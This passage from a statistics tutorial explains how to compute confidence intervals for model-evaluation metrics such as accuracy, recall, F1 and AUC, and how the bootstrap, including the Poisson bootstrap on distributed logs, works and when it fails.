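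Miller's examples run from 164 questions to almost 10,000, whereas Bowyer and colleagues are concerned with specialised benchmarks, such as a mathematics competition with 15 problems or FrontierMath. FrontierMath's roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three. Small slices of a large dataset raise the same concern.

The number of right and wrong answers is a better guide than the number of questions. Extending the calculation by Brown and colleagues to 50 expected errors gives a coverage of about 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. Miller's formula is therefore safe when the test contains at least about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and this is true of most benchmarks with thousands of questions. Below 100 questions no test can meet that condition, and Bowyer and colleagues are right whatever the model's accuracy. In between, it depends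 on the score:

- One of Miller's illustrations is a 164-question coding test with a score of 83.6%, or about 27 errors. The normal interval is 77.9% to 89.3% and the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 88.5%, so the choice hardly matters.
- A model that makes five errors in 1,000 questions has a normal interval of 99.1% to 99.9% and a Wilson interval of 98.8% to 99.8%. The normal interval puts the highest plausible error rate at 0.9% instead of 1.2%, which would matter to anyone using the test to set a limit on errors.

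For scores of 0 or 1, the Wilson interval is a sensible default at any sample size, since it takes negligible extra computation and matches the normal interval on large samples. If the records come in groups, the analyst can replace $n$ with the equivalent number of independent records.

The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta formulas do not apply when answers can get partial credit, such as a score of 0.6. Those scores need the general standard error, which is based on their standard deviation. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for such scores too. This makes the intervals too wide, because for a given average, scores between 0 and 1 have the largest variance when every score is either 0 or 1.

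### Precision, recall and other ratios of sums

A spam filter that flags messages can fail in two ways. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags. With TP for true positives (spam that it flags), FP for false positives (good mail that it flags) and FN for false negatives (spam that it misses),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

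If every message is an independent unit, precision and recall are ordinary proportions and the Wilson interval works for both. Only $n$ changes, to the number of flagged messages for precision and the number of actual spam messages for recall.

Recall can be uncertain even on a huge dataset because the width of its interval depends on the number of positives, not the total number of records. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are positive and a model finds 800 of them. The standard error of the 80% recall is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000} = 1.26$ points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points. Accuracy on the same data would have an interval of only a few thousandths of a point, but a model that flagged nothing would have 99.9% accuracy.

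When one user has many records, the calculation changes because the metric is a ratio of two sums that both vary from user to user. The delta method treats this as a ratio of per-user averages and approximates it with a straight line near their true values. This reduces the problem to a single average.

Let unit $i$ contribute $y_i$ to the numerator and $x_i$ to the denominator. For recall, $x_i$ is the number of positives that the user owns and $y_i$ is the number that the model found. The estimate is $\hat R = \sum y_i / \sum x_i = \bar y/\bar x$, and the true ratio is $R$. The error in the estimate is exactly

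$$\hat R - R = \frac{\bar y - R\bar x}{\bar x}$$

The numerator is the average of the residuals $y_i - Rx_i$. A residual shows how many more successes a unit had than its share of the denominator would predict, and the residuals average zero in the population. The only approximation is to treat the $\bar x$ underneath as a fixed number. After that, the standard error of the ratio is the standard error of an ordinary average, divided by $\bar x$. With the estimate $\hat R$ in place of $R$, it simplifies to

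$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \hat R x_i)^2}}{\sum_i x_i}$$

In the recall example with independent records, the 800 positives the model found each have a residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the 200 it missed each have −0.8. The negatives have a residual of zero. The squared residuals add up to 32 + 128 = 160. The square root of that is 12.6, and dividing by the 1,000 positives gives a standard error of 1.26 points, as before.

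Suppose the same 1,000 positives belong to 200 users with five each, and the model finds all five for 160 users and none for the other 40. The residual is 5 − 4 = 1 for each of the 160 users and 0 − 4 = −4 for each of the 40. The squared residuals add up to 800 over all 200 users, so the standard error is 2.83 points and the interval widens from ±2.5 to ±5.5 points. The same formula gives the clustered standard error for accuracy if $x_i$ is the number of questions in a group and $y_i$ is the number of right answers.

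Expanding the square shows that the formula needs only the sums of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$ over the units. Each machine can compute its own sums and pass them on, but each user's records must first be brought together, which can take too many computing resources on some distributed logs.

*Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes how Microsoft uses the delta method every day in its platform for online experiments. Deng, Knoblich and Lu checked the method by simulating 10,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes and distributions, and computing a nominal 95% interval for the ratio of two averages from each dataset. With 20 units, the intervals contained the true ratio between 93.2% and 94.2% of the time. With 200 units or more, coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of 95%.

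They also compared the delta method with Fieller's interval, which allows for uncertainty in the denominator. Fieller's interval was more accurate in some of the smallest samples, with 94.0% coverage compared with 93.2% for the delta method, but the difference had disappeared by 2,000 units.

Deng and colleagues say that the delta method requires only big data, but their simulations used denominators that were easy to estimate, such as the share of units with an outcome that occurs half the time. Recall on rare positives is harder, since 200 records with 0.1% positives would probably contain none. The method's accuracy depends on the relative standard error of the denominator, which is the standard error of $\bar x$ divided by $\bar x$. For independent rare events, this is about $1/\sqrt{\text{count}}$. It is 3% with 1,000 positives, where the delta method works well, and 32% with ten positives,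 where it does not. A reasonable working limit is 10%, or about 100 independent events in the denominator. If the denominator's own interval reaches zero, Fieller's interval has no finite limits, which is correct because the data cannot bound the ratio.

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it simplifies to a ratio of sums:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

The delta method therefore applies directly. A true positive adds 2 to both the top and the bottom, so its residual is $2(1-F_1)$. A false positive or a false negative adds 1 to the bottom only, so its residual is $-F_1$. True negatives add nothing. Squaring and summing gives

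$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2TP+FP+FN}}$$

Suppose the model that found 800 of the 1,000 positives also raised 400 false alarms. Its precision is 66.7%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 1,600/2,200 = 72.7%. The standard error of F1 is 1.07 points, which gives an interval of 70.6% to 74.8%. When records are grouped by user, the analyst adds up each user's residuals and then squares the sum.

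The formula inherits the faults of the normal interval for accuracy. A model with 15 true positives and no errors gets an F1 of 100% and an interval of zero width. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, found a simple repair. They use a related proportion,

$$F^* = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

which is the share of true positives among all records that are either positive or flagged. F1 equals $2F^*/(1+F^*)$, so it rises whenever $F^*$ rises. The analyst can compute the Wilson interval for $F^*$ and convert both ends into F1. For 15 true positives and no errors, the converted interval is 88.6% to 100%. For the larger example, it is 70.6% to 74.8%, the same as from the delta method. In simulations by Lam and colleagues, this method and a second one based on the same idea had better coverage and length than the normal and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

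Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for F1. It adds one to each of the four counts (TP, FP, FN and true negatives), draws 2,000 plausible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution, and computes F1 for each. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those values. In their simulations, its coverage closely matched the stated level. The extra counts pull F1 towards 50%, because one TP, one FP and one FN alone give an F1 of 50%. This effect is negligible with hundreds of positives but noticeable with five.

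Some tests score each question with an F1 based on the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, then report the average. That average is an ordinary mean of fractional scores, so its confidence interval doesn't need a ratio formula.

### AUC

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Its estimate is the share of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks correctly. A million records with 1,000 positives make 999 million pairs, but these are far from independent. Every positive appears in 999,000 of them, so one badly scored positive can cause the model to misrank hundreds of thousands of pairs.

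DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, gave the standard solution. It replaces the pairs with one number per record, called a placement. For a positive record, the placement is the share of negatives that score below it. For a negative record, it is the share of positives that score above it. Both sets of placements average exactly the AUC. If $S_+^2$ and $S_-^2$ are the variances of the two sets, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, then

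$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{S_+^2}{n_+}+\frac{S_-^2}{n_-}}$$

For example, take four positives with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five negatives with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

1. The positives have placements of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. The positive that scored 0.6, for instance, beats four of the five negatives.
2. The negatives have placements of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1.
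3. Both sets average 0.8, which is the AUC.
4. The variances are 0.08 and 0.044, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.08/4+0.044/5} = 0.17$.

The normal interval runs from 0.47 to 1.13, but AUC cannot exceed 1. A common remedy is to build the interval for $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$, which has no upper limit, and convert the endpoints back to AUC. This gives 0.33 to 0.97, which is wide because there are only nine records.

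Comparing every positive with every negative is slow on large data, since half a million of each makes 250 billion pairs. Sorting avoids this, because the number of negatives below a positive equals its rank among all records minus its rank among the positives. In the example, the positive that scored 0.6 ranks sixth from the bottom overall and second among the positives, so four negatives lie below it. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, write the whole variance in terms of such ranks, using average ranks for ties.

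The fast algorithm in *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015) uses the same device. Its running time grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of records, instead of n². *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) achieves a similar saving for a broader family of measures in which the outcome can take more than two values.

When data is spread over many machines, each machine can count its positives and negatives in, say, 10,000 narrow score bands. These counts, summed across machines, are enough to calculate every placement. Records in the same band count as ties, which changes the AUC slightly, and narrower bands reduce the change.

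**Why the rarer class mostly determines the width.** Each class has its own term in the formula, and adding records to one class shrinks only that term. The table is for a model with an AUC of 0.90 whose scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, which makes the variance of the placements about 0.022 in both.

| Positives | Negatives | 95% interval for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
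| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.013 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±0.0097 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | ±0.0093 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | ±0.0006 |

With 1,000 positives, going from 10,000 negatives to almost a million barely narrows the interval for AUC. A team can therefore keep all the positives and sample ten random negatives for each, and the interval will be only slightly wider. The AUC estimate stays unbiased because AUC does not depend on the proportion of positives. Precision does depend on it, so calculating precision from such a sample requires reweighting.

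These figures depend on how the scores are distributed, but Brunner and Konietschke show that their variance estimate never exceeds $\text{AUC}(1-\text{AUC})/(m-1)$ whatever the distribution, where $m$ is the size of the smaller class. At worst, an AUC is therefore about as uncertain as a proportion measured on the smaller class alone. For an AUC of 0.90 with 1,000 positives as the smaller class, the 95% interval is at most ±0.019.

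**Small samples.** DeLong's variance estimate can be too high or too low in small samples. Brunner and Konietschke give an unbiased version and recommend it, but the bias shrinks as the product of the two class sizes grows, so it is negligible on large data. Assuming that the estimated AUC is normally distributed is a bigger problem. In simulations from *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, with 40 records and a true AUC of 0.9, three standard 95% intervals covered the truth only 88% to 90% of the time. Coverage improved with more records and got worse as the AUC approached 1. When the estimated AUC is exactly 1, every placement is 1 and the interval has zero width. Given the limit above, the Wilson interval for a perfect score on $m$ records is a cautious substitute.

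Large studies can run into the same problem when they calculate an AUC for each subgroup. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports AUCs for a model that predicts many diseases. For each disease, the researchers calculated an AUC and a DeLong variance within five-year age brackets, separately by sex, and averaged over the brackets with more than two cases. In a bracket with three cases, the variance estimate is based on only three placements, so it is very unstable, and it is almost zero if the model ranks all three cases at the top. The variance of the average is also calculated as if the brackets were independent. If one healthy person serves as a comparison in several brackets, the brackets are correlated and the interval is too narrow.

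**Grouped records.** DeLong's method assumes independent records, but it extends to groups as the ratio formula does. Each positive contributes (placement − AUC)/$n_+$ to the error in the AUC, and each negative contributes (placement − AUC)/$n_-$. The analyst adds up each user's contributions, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared user totals. Such a contribution is called an influence function, and *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes DeLong's method in those terms.

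### What each formula assumes and how to tell when it fails

All of these formulas assume that the model is fixed and the test data are a fresh random sample. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that DeLong's method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how the developers trained the model, but the training data must be independent of the test data. For accuracy, precision, recall and F1, the threshold for flagging a record must also be fixed in advance. If a team picks the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data, that F1 is too high on average, and an interval around it does not correct for the bias.

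| Formula | Further assumptions | Signs of failure | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval for accuracy | At least about 50 right and 50 wrong answers | Zero width, or an end below 0% or above 100% | Wilson interval |
| Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals | Independent records that score 0 or 1 | Partial credit, or a clustered standard error well above the naive one | Standard error of the scores, clustered if necessary |
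| Delta method for ratios | Many independent units, and a denominator with a relative standard error below about 10% | A few units account for most of the sum of squared residuals, or an end falls outside the possible range | Fieller's interval, or a Wilson-based interval if the records are independent |
| DeLong's method for AUC | Independent records, and at least several dozen in the rarer class | An AUC of 1 with zero width, or an upper end above 1 | Interval on the log-odds scale, or the Wilson interval on the smaller class |

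## How the bootstrap works and when it fails

Many metrics, such as the median response time or an F1 score averaged over several classes, have no simple formula for a confidence interval. The bootstrap can estimate their uncertainty by recomputing the metric on many random resamples of the evaluation data and measuring the spread of the results. It requires only the model's stored results and the code that computes the metric.

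### The procedure on five records

Suppose a model predicts how long food deliveries will take. On five orders its predictions are off by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11 minutes, so its average error is 4 minutes. The bootstrap has four steps.

1. Draw five records at random from the five, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some records will come up more than once and others not at all. One possible resample is 2, 11, 1, 2, 2.
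2. Recompute the metric on the resample. The average is 3.6 minutes, which is one replicate.
3. Repeat many times. The resample 4, 4, 1, 11, 11 gives 6.2 minutes, and 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 gives 1.6.
4. Measure the spread of the replicates. Their standard deviation, 1.62 minutes, estimates the standard error. The middle 95% of them run from 1.6 to 7.6 minutes, which is one kind of 95% interval.

Five records allow only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ different draws, so these figures come from listing them all. Larger datasets need random resamples. tidymodels' *Confidence Intervals for Performance Metrics*, an R tutorial, applies the same steps to a delivery-time model with about 2,000 test orders. The model's root mean squared error is 2.20 minutes, and 2,000 resamples give a 90% interval of 2.11 to 2.27 minutes.

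### Why resampling imitates new samples

Drawing many new samples from the population and scoring the model on each would measure sampling noise directly, but this is usually impractical. The bootstrap instead uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calls this the plug-in principle. Analysts also apply it when they use observed accuracy in place of true accuracy in the standard error formula. The bootstrap substitutes the sample's whole distribution for the population's, so if one in five sampled orders has an error of 11 minutes, it treats one in five orders in the population as having that error.

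The replicates centre on the observed score of 4 minutes, not on the true average error, so averaging them does not improve the estimate. Even a million resamples contain no more information about deliveries than the five orders do. The distances between the replicates and the score are useful because they approximate how far the score may be from the true average error.

The approximation is slightly too narrow, because a sample varies less around its own average than around the true one. For an average of $n$ records, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Here it is 1.62 minutes instead of 1.82, but with thousands of records the difference is negligible. It can persist in a large dataset if the analyst resamples within small subgroups. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare cheating that had two people in each subgroup. The factor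 is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, so the standard error would be 29% too small however many subgroups the survey had.

### Four intervals from the same replicates

The same replicates can give several different intervals. The table shows the four most common ones for the delivery example, with the number of replicates each needs.

| Interval | Construction | Result (minutes) | What it corrects | Replicates |
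|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Score ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors | 0.8 to 7.2 | Nothing, but it needs no formula for the standard error | 5,000 |
| Percentile | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the replicates | 1.6 to 7.6 | Part of the skew | 15,000 |
| Basic | Twice the score minus each end of the percentile interval | 0.4 to 6.4 | Simple bias | 15,000 |
| BCa | Adjusted percentiles of the replicates | 2.0 to 9.6 | Bias and skew | 15,000 or more |

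The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected about the score. The replicates run from 2.4 minutes below the score to 3.6 above it. If the score differs from the true value in the same way that the replicates differ from the score, the true value lies between 3.6 minutes below the score and 2.4 above it. This works when the metric is too high or too low by a constant amount on average.

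Basic and percentile bootstrap intervals go wrong with skewed data such as delivery errors. A sample that happens to miss the long delays has both a low average and a small spread, so a good interval has to extend further above the average than below it. The basic interval extends further below. The percentile interval extends further above, but Hesterberg shows that for an average it makes only about a third of the necessary correction. It also counts any simple bias twice, once in the score and again in the replicates.

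BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", changes which percentiles form the ends of the interval:

$$\alpha_1 = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 - 1.96)}\right), \qquad \alpha_2 = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 + 1.96)}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The constant $z_0$ measures bias. In the example, 58% of the replicates are at or below the score, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.20 with that probability, so $z_0 = 0.20$. The constant $a$ measures skew. To find it, the analyst leaves out each record in turn and recomputes the metric. If $d_i$ is the average of these results minus the result without record $i$, then

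$$a = \frac{\sum d_i^3}{6\left(\sum d_i^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

which is 0.093 for the five deliveries. The ends of the interval move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 9th and the 99.8th. If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, BCa gives the percentile interval.

The bootstrap-t interval is a fifth option for averages. It divides each replicate's distance from the score by that resample's own standard error, and uses the percentiles of these ratios instead of ±1.96. Hesterberg simulated averages of strongly skewed (exponential) data to find how many records each interval needs before it misses the true value between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side (2.5% is ideal). The bootstrap-t needed about 100 records, the percentile interval about 2,400, the normal interval about 5,000 and the basic interval over 8,000.

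**How many replicates to use.** Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 200 replicates were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg's much higher figures, used in the table, come from a stricter aim. The share of replicates below the true 2.5th percentile should be between 2.25% and 2.75% in 95% of runs, so

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975}{r}} \le 0.0025$$

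which requires $r$, the number of replicates, to be about 15,000. Fewer replicates barely change the coverage, because some intervals come out too long and others too short. But two people analysing the same data can then get different intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more for borderline results. BCa needs the most, since its upper end in the delivery example depends on the top 0.2% of replicates, or about 20 out of 10,000.

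### A large test on medical images

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared these intervals on results from real models. They used 12 tasks in which a model classifies an image and 12 in which it outlines a structure such as a tumour, with 19 models for each kind of task, giving 456 model-task pairs. For each pair they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's results and treated it as the population, so the true score was known. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, mostly from 10 to 250 images, and built bootstrap intervals with 9,999 resamples per sample.

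For accuracy on 10 images, the Wilson interval had median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. Wilson was significantly better than all three types of bootstrap at every sample size, although the gap mattered only below about 25 images. Bowyer and colleagues had also found Wilson reliable on small simulated tests.

With 10 images, the t interval worked best for the average overlap between a model's outline and the reference outline. It is the normal interval with a larger multiplier for small samples, 2.26 instead of 1.96 for 10 images. Its coverage was 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap intervals. With 50 images, BCa did just as well.

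The three bootstrap intervals differed in reliability:

- **Percentile** was the most robust across metrics.
- **Basic** usually had the worst coverage. The main exception was average precision, a summary of precision at different thresholds, when averaged over classes. Its usual estimate is known to be too high, which may explain why the basic interval did better there.
- **BCa** was the best of the three for averages, especially of skewed scores, but its coverage for medians fell as the sample grew. Leaving out one record can change a median to at most three different values, too few to estimate $a$.

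The result for medians has practical consequences because SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes BCa by default.

The samples in this study are small compared with web-scale datasets, but similar in size to many slices of them. The smoothed distributions only approximate real populations, although the conclusions held when André and colleagues changed the smoothing method.

### When the records come in groups

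The bootstrap assumes that the analyst resamples independent units. In the earlier reading test, where all the wrong answers fell on 10 of the 100 passages, resampling individual questions gives a standard error of 0.95 points, the same as the naive formula. Resampling passages gives the correct 3.0.

To resample passages, the analyst draws 100 of them with replacement and keeps all ten questions from each. A passage drawn twice counts twice. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives the same advice for speech data with several recordings per speaker. Qiu's results for ten templates show that resampling whole groups still requires a reasonable number of groups.

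### When the sample misses rare events

The sample must also resemble the population, since a resample cannot contain anything the sample lacks. In the study by André and colleagues, the worst failures for accuracy came from a set of skin images in which 98% belonged to one class. Seven models were about 98% accurate. For six of them, the 95% percentile interval computed from 50 images contained the true accuracy only 57% to 59% of the time.

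Samples without errors can explain nearly all of this undercoverage. A model with 98.2% accuracy makes no errors on 50 images about 40% of the time. Every bootstrap resample then scores 100%, so the interval has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

A sample of thousands can have the same problem if the metric depends on rare, extreme values. Suppose again that one user in 10,000 spends $1,000 and the others spend nothing. A sample of 10,000 users contains no spenders 37% of the time, and the bootstrap interval is then $0 to $0, although the true average is 10 cents.

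### When the metric is an extreme or at the edge of its range

The metric must also vary smoothly, so that small changes in the data cause small changes in the score. The maximum does not meet this condition. Suppose a team measures $n$ responses to estimate the longest response time a system can produce. A resample contains the slowest response with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 63% for large $n$. Roughly 63% of the replicates therefore equal the observed maximum, and none can exceed it. If the true maximum is higher than anything in the sample, the percentile interval never contains it, however many responses the team measures.

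The bootstrap can also fail for a quantity that cannot be negative when its true value is zero. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, gives the example of an average known to be nonnegative. The analyst estimates it with the sample average, or with zero if the sample average is negative. If the true average is zero, half of all fresh samples would give an estimate of zero. But if the sample average happens to be one standard error above zero, only 16% of the bootstrap replicates are zero, and if it is one standard error below, 84% are. More data does not help, because the sample average still typically lands about one standard error from the truth. Calibration error also cannot be negative and has a similar problem.

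For averages, Horowitz cites a theorem by Enno Mammen that the bootstrap works in large samples if and only if the normal approximation does. The bootstrap therefore fails for an average when the data's tails are too heavy for the central limit theorem. One remedy for extremes and edge cases is subsampling, in which the analyst draws samples smaller than $n$ without replacement. Each subsample is itself a sample from the population, so the method works under much weaker conditions, but the analyst has to rescale the spread to the full sample size.

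*Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) uses the replicates to detect such failures. When the usual assumptions hold, suitably standardised replicates closely follow a normal distribution, so an ordinary normality test can reveal infinite variance or a value at the edge of its range. The number of replicates tested must not be too large for the sample size; under that restriction, passing the test does not distort the interval computed afterwards. However, the test would not reveal the wrong choice of unit, because resampling questions instead of passages gives replicates that look normal but have too little spread.

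### A trained model or a training method

All the intervals so far describe one trained model, whose predictions stay the same while the test data vary. They are the right intervals for a company deciding whether to deploy that model. But a researcher who says that a new training method works better is making a claim about models that other people will train, and those models' scores will also depend on the training data and on the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights.

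Ferrer and colleagues recommend training several models with different seeds, bootstrapping the test data for each, and pooling all the replicates. Suppose five seeds give accuracies of 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92% on the same 1,000 independent questions. The interval for the middle model alone is 88.1% to 91.9%, and the pooled interval is about 86.7% to 93.0%. The pooled interval is a range of scores that one new training run might get. It is wider than an interval for the method's average score, because averaging over seeds cancels some of the variation between them.

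If the claim is meant to hold for other training data, the researcher should also resample the training set and train a new model on each resample. Training takes so much compute that researchers can usually do this for only a few resamples. If the training set is not resampled, Ferrer and colleagues advise stating that the gain applies to one specific training set. Using the same seed for two methods does not make the comparison fair, because one seed can affect them very differently.

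### Choosing between a formula and a bootstrap

If a metric has a confidence interval formula and its conditions hold, the formula is a better choice than the bootstrap because it gives the same answer every time and takes much less computation on large data. André and colleagues needed about 7 minutes to bootstrap the accuracy on a million records with 9,999 resamples, and 2.4 hours for the AUC, using unoptimised code on one laptop core.

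The percentile bootstrap is a good choice when a standard error formula is unavailable or difficult to derive. It should resample independent units and use at least 10,000 replicates. Hesterberg describes a Google system that estimates the effect of advertising through two regression models in sequence. A formula for its standard error is possible in theory, but someone would have to update it every time the models changed, so Google uses the bootstrap. For averages of skewed scores, the bootstrap-t or BCa is better than the percentile interval, but BCa is unsuitable for medians.

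Neither a formula nor the bootstrap is reliable for averages when there are only a handful of independent units or when a few extreme records determine the result. Such cases need more data. Instead of a maximum, it is usually better to report and bootstrap a high percentile, such as the response time that 99% of requests stay under, provided that at least several dozen responses are slower than that.

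## Bootstrapping data spread over many machines

A laptop can bootstrap a million records in minutes because they all fit in memory. The logs of a large web service are too big to fit in one machine's memory. They are spread over many machines in no useful order, and an analysis usually reads each record only once. The bootstrap still works under these conditions if the analyst changes how it draws random weights.

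### Why the ordinary bootstrap cannot run on a stream

A resample amounts to a list of counts, which record how many times each record was drawn. Najmi's *An introduction to the Poisson bootstrap* uses a sample of four values: 1.1, 2.3, 2.7 and 4.0. The resample 4.0, 2.7, 2.3, 4.0 has the counts 0, 1, 1 and 2. The counts always add up to $n$, the number of records, because the ordinary bootstrap makes exactly $n$ draws. If each value is on a different machine, the count for 4.0 can be 2 only if the counts on the other three machines add up to 2. With a billion records and a thousand resamples, coordinating the counts would take an enormous amount of communication. The ordinary bootstrap is impossible on a stream, because each draw picks a given record with probability $1/n$ and $n$ is unknown until the last record arrives.

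*Communication-Efficient and Memory-Aware Parallel Bootstrapping using MPI* (Zhang, 2025) keeps the ordinary bootstrap but reduces communication between machines. The machines use the same synchronised sequence of random numbers, so they make the same draws without exchanging them, and they send each other summary statistics instead of resampled data. This suits a cluster with a fixed dataset, but the draws still depend on $n$.

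### Replacing the counts with Poisson weights

The alternative is to give up the fixed total and let every record have its own independent count. In the ordinary bootstrap, a single record gets $n$ chances of being drawn, each with probability $1/n$, so its count $K$ has a binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}=\frac{1}{k!}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{n^k}\cdot\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

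For any fixed $k$, the middle factor tends to 1 as $n$ grows and the last one tends to $e^{-1}$. The probability therefore tends to $e^{-1}/k!$, which is the Poisson distribution with mean 1. It does not contain $n$, so a machine can draw a weight for a record without any information about the others. The approximation is already close for small samples:

| Count | Binomial, $n=10$ | Binomial, $n=100$ | Poisson(1) |
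|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

With Poisson weights, the size of a resample varies around $n$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so a resample from a million records usually has between 998,000 and 1,002,000 records. This doesn't affect an average or a ratio, because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but it does affect a total. If a model gets 900,000 of a million questions right, the standard error of the number of right answers is 300 with the ordinary bootstrap and 949 with Poisson weights. The larger figure is correct only if the number of questions would also vary in a repeat of the evaluation, as it does with a day's traffic.

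A resample can also be empty, with probability $e^{-n}$. This probability is negligible for a hundred records but not for very small slices. In a slice with five positive cases, about 7 in 1,000 replicates will contain no positives, which leaves recall undefined. Chamandy and colleagues prove that, once empty resamples are excluded, the Poisson and ordinary bootstraps are closer to each other in large samples than either is to the true distribution of the score.

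### One pass over the data

The Poisson bootstrap computes all its replicates, $B$ in number, in a single pass. For each record, the machine that reads it does the following:

1. It hashes the identifier of the record's independent unit, such as a user ID. A hash function turns the same input into the same number every time, but the numbers look random.
2. It uses that number as the seed of a random number generator and draws $B$ weights from Poisson(1), one per replicate.
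3. It multiplies the record's contributions to the metric's numerator and denominator by each weight and adds them to that replicate's running totals.

When the machines have finished, a central program adds up their totals for each replicate and divides to get the metric. Because the seed depends only on the user, all of a user's records get the same weights wherever they are stored. Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, seed replicate $b$ for user $u$ with $g(h(u)+b)$, where $g$ and $h$ are hash functions.

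Suppose Najmi's four values form two independent pairs, with identifiers 1703 and 4306, and each pair is split between machines A and B.

| Machine | Pair | Value | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1703 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 4306 | 2.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4306 | 2.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1703 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The machines compute their sums and counts without exchanging records. For the first replicate, machine A reports a sum of 1.1 and a count of 1, and machine B reports a sum of 4.0 and a count of 1, so the average is 5.1/2 = 2.55. The averages for the second and third replicates are 5.0/2 = 2.50 and 10.2/4 = 2.55.

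The same method works for an AUC if each replicate keeps weighted counts of positives and negatives in score bands. With 10,000 bands and 1,000 replicates, each machine holds 20 million counts, or about 160 megabytes.

Online experiments often use a hash of the user ID to decide who sees which version of a product. Chamandy and colleagues used an unrelated hash for the bootstrap weights so that the weights would not depend on the version a user saw.

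### Why the delta method breaks when users are scattered

When a formula exists, it is usually preferable to a bootstrap, but the bootstrap can be better on distributed logs. For a ratio such as recall, the delta method sums each user's residuals and squares the total. If a user's data is split across machines, each machine can square only its own part of the total, which leaves out the products between the parts.

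In the earlier example, where the model found either all or none of each user's five positives, the correct standard error of recall was 2.83 points. If three of each user's positives are on one machine and two on another, squaring the partial totals gives 2.04 points. If every record is on its own machine, the result is 1.26 points, as if all the records were independent. The interval then depends on how the data are stored.

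Grouping each user's records first would fix this, but Google has almost as many users as clicks, so the intermediate table would be nearly as large as the logs.

The Poisson bootstrap avoids the problem. If $r_u$ is user $u$'s total residual, $x_u$ the user's contribution to the denominator and $w_u$ the user's weight, then a replicate differs from the observed ratio by

$$\frac{\sum_u w_u r_u}{\sum_u w_u x_u}$$

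The weights are independent with variance 1, so the numerator has variance $\sum_u r_u^2$, the same sum of squares used in the delta method. Each machine multiplies its part of $r_u$ by the same $w_u$, and adding these products across machines gives $w_u r_u$.

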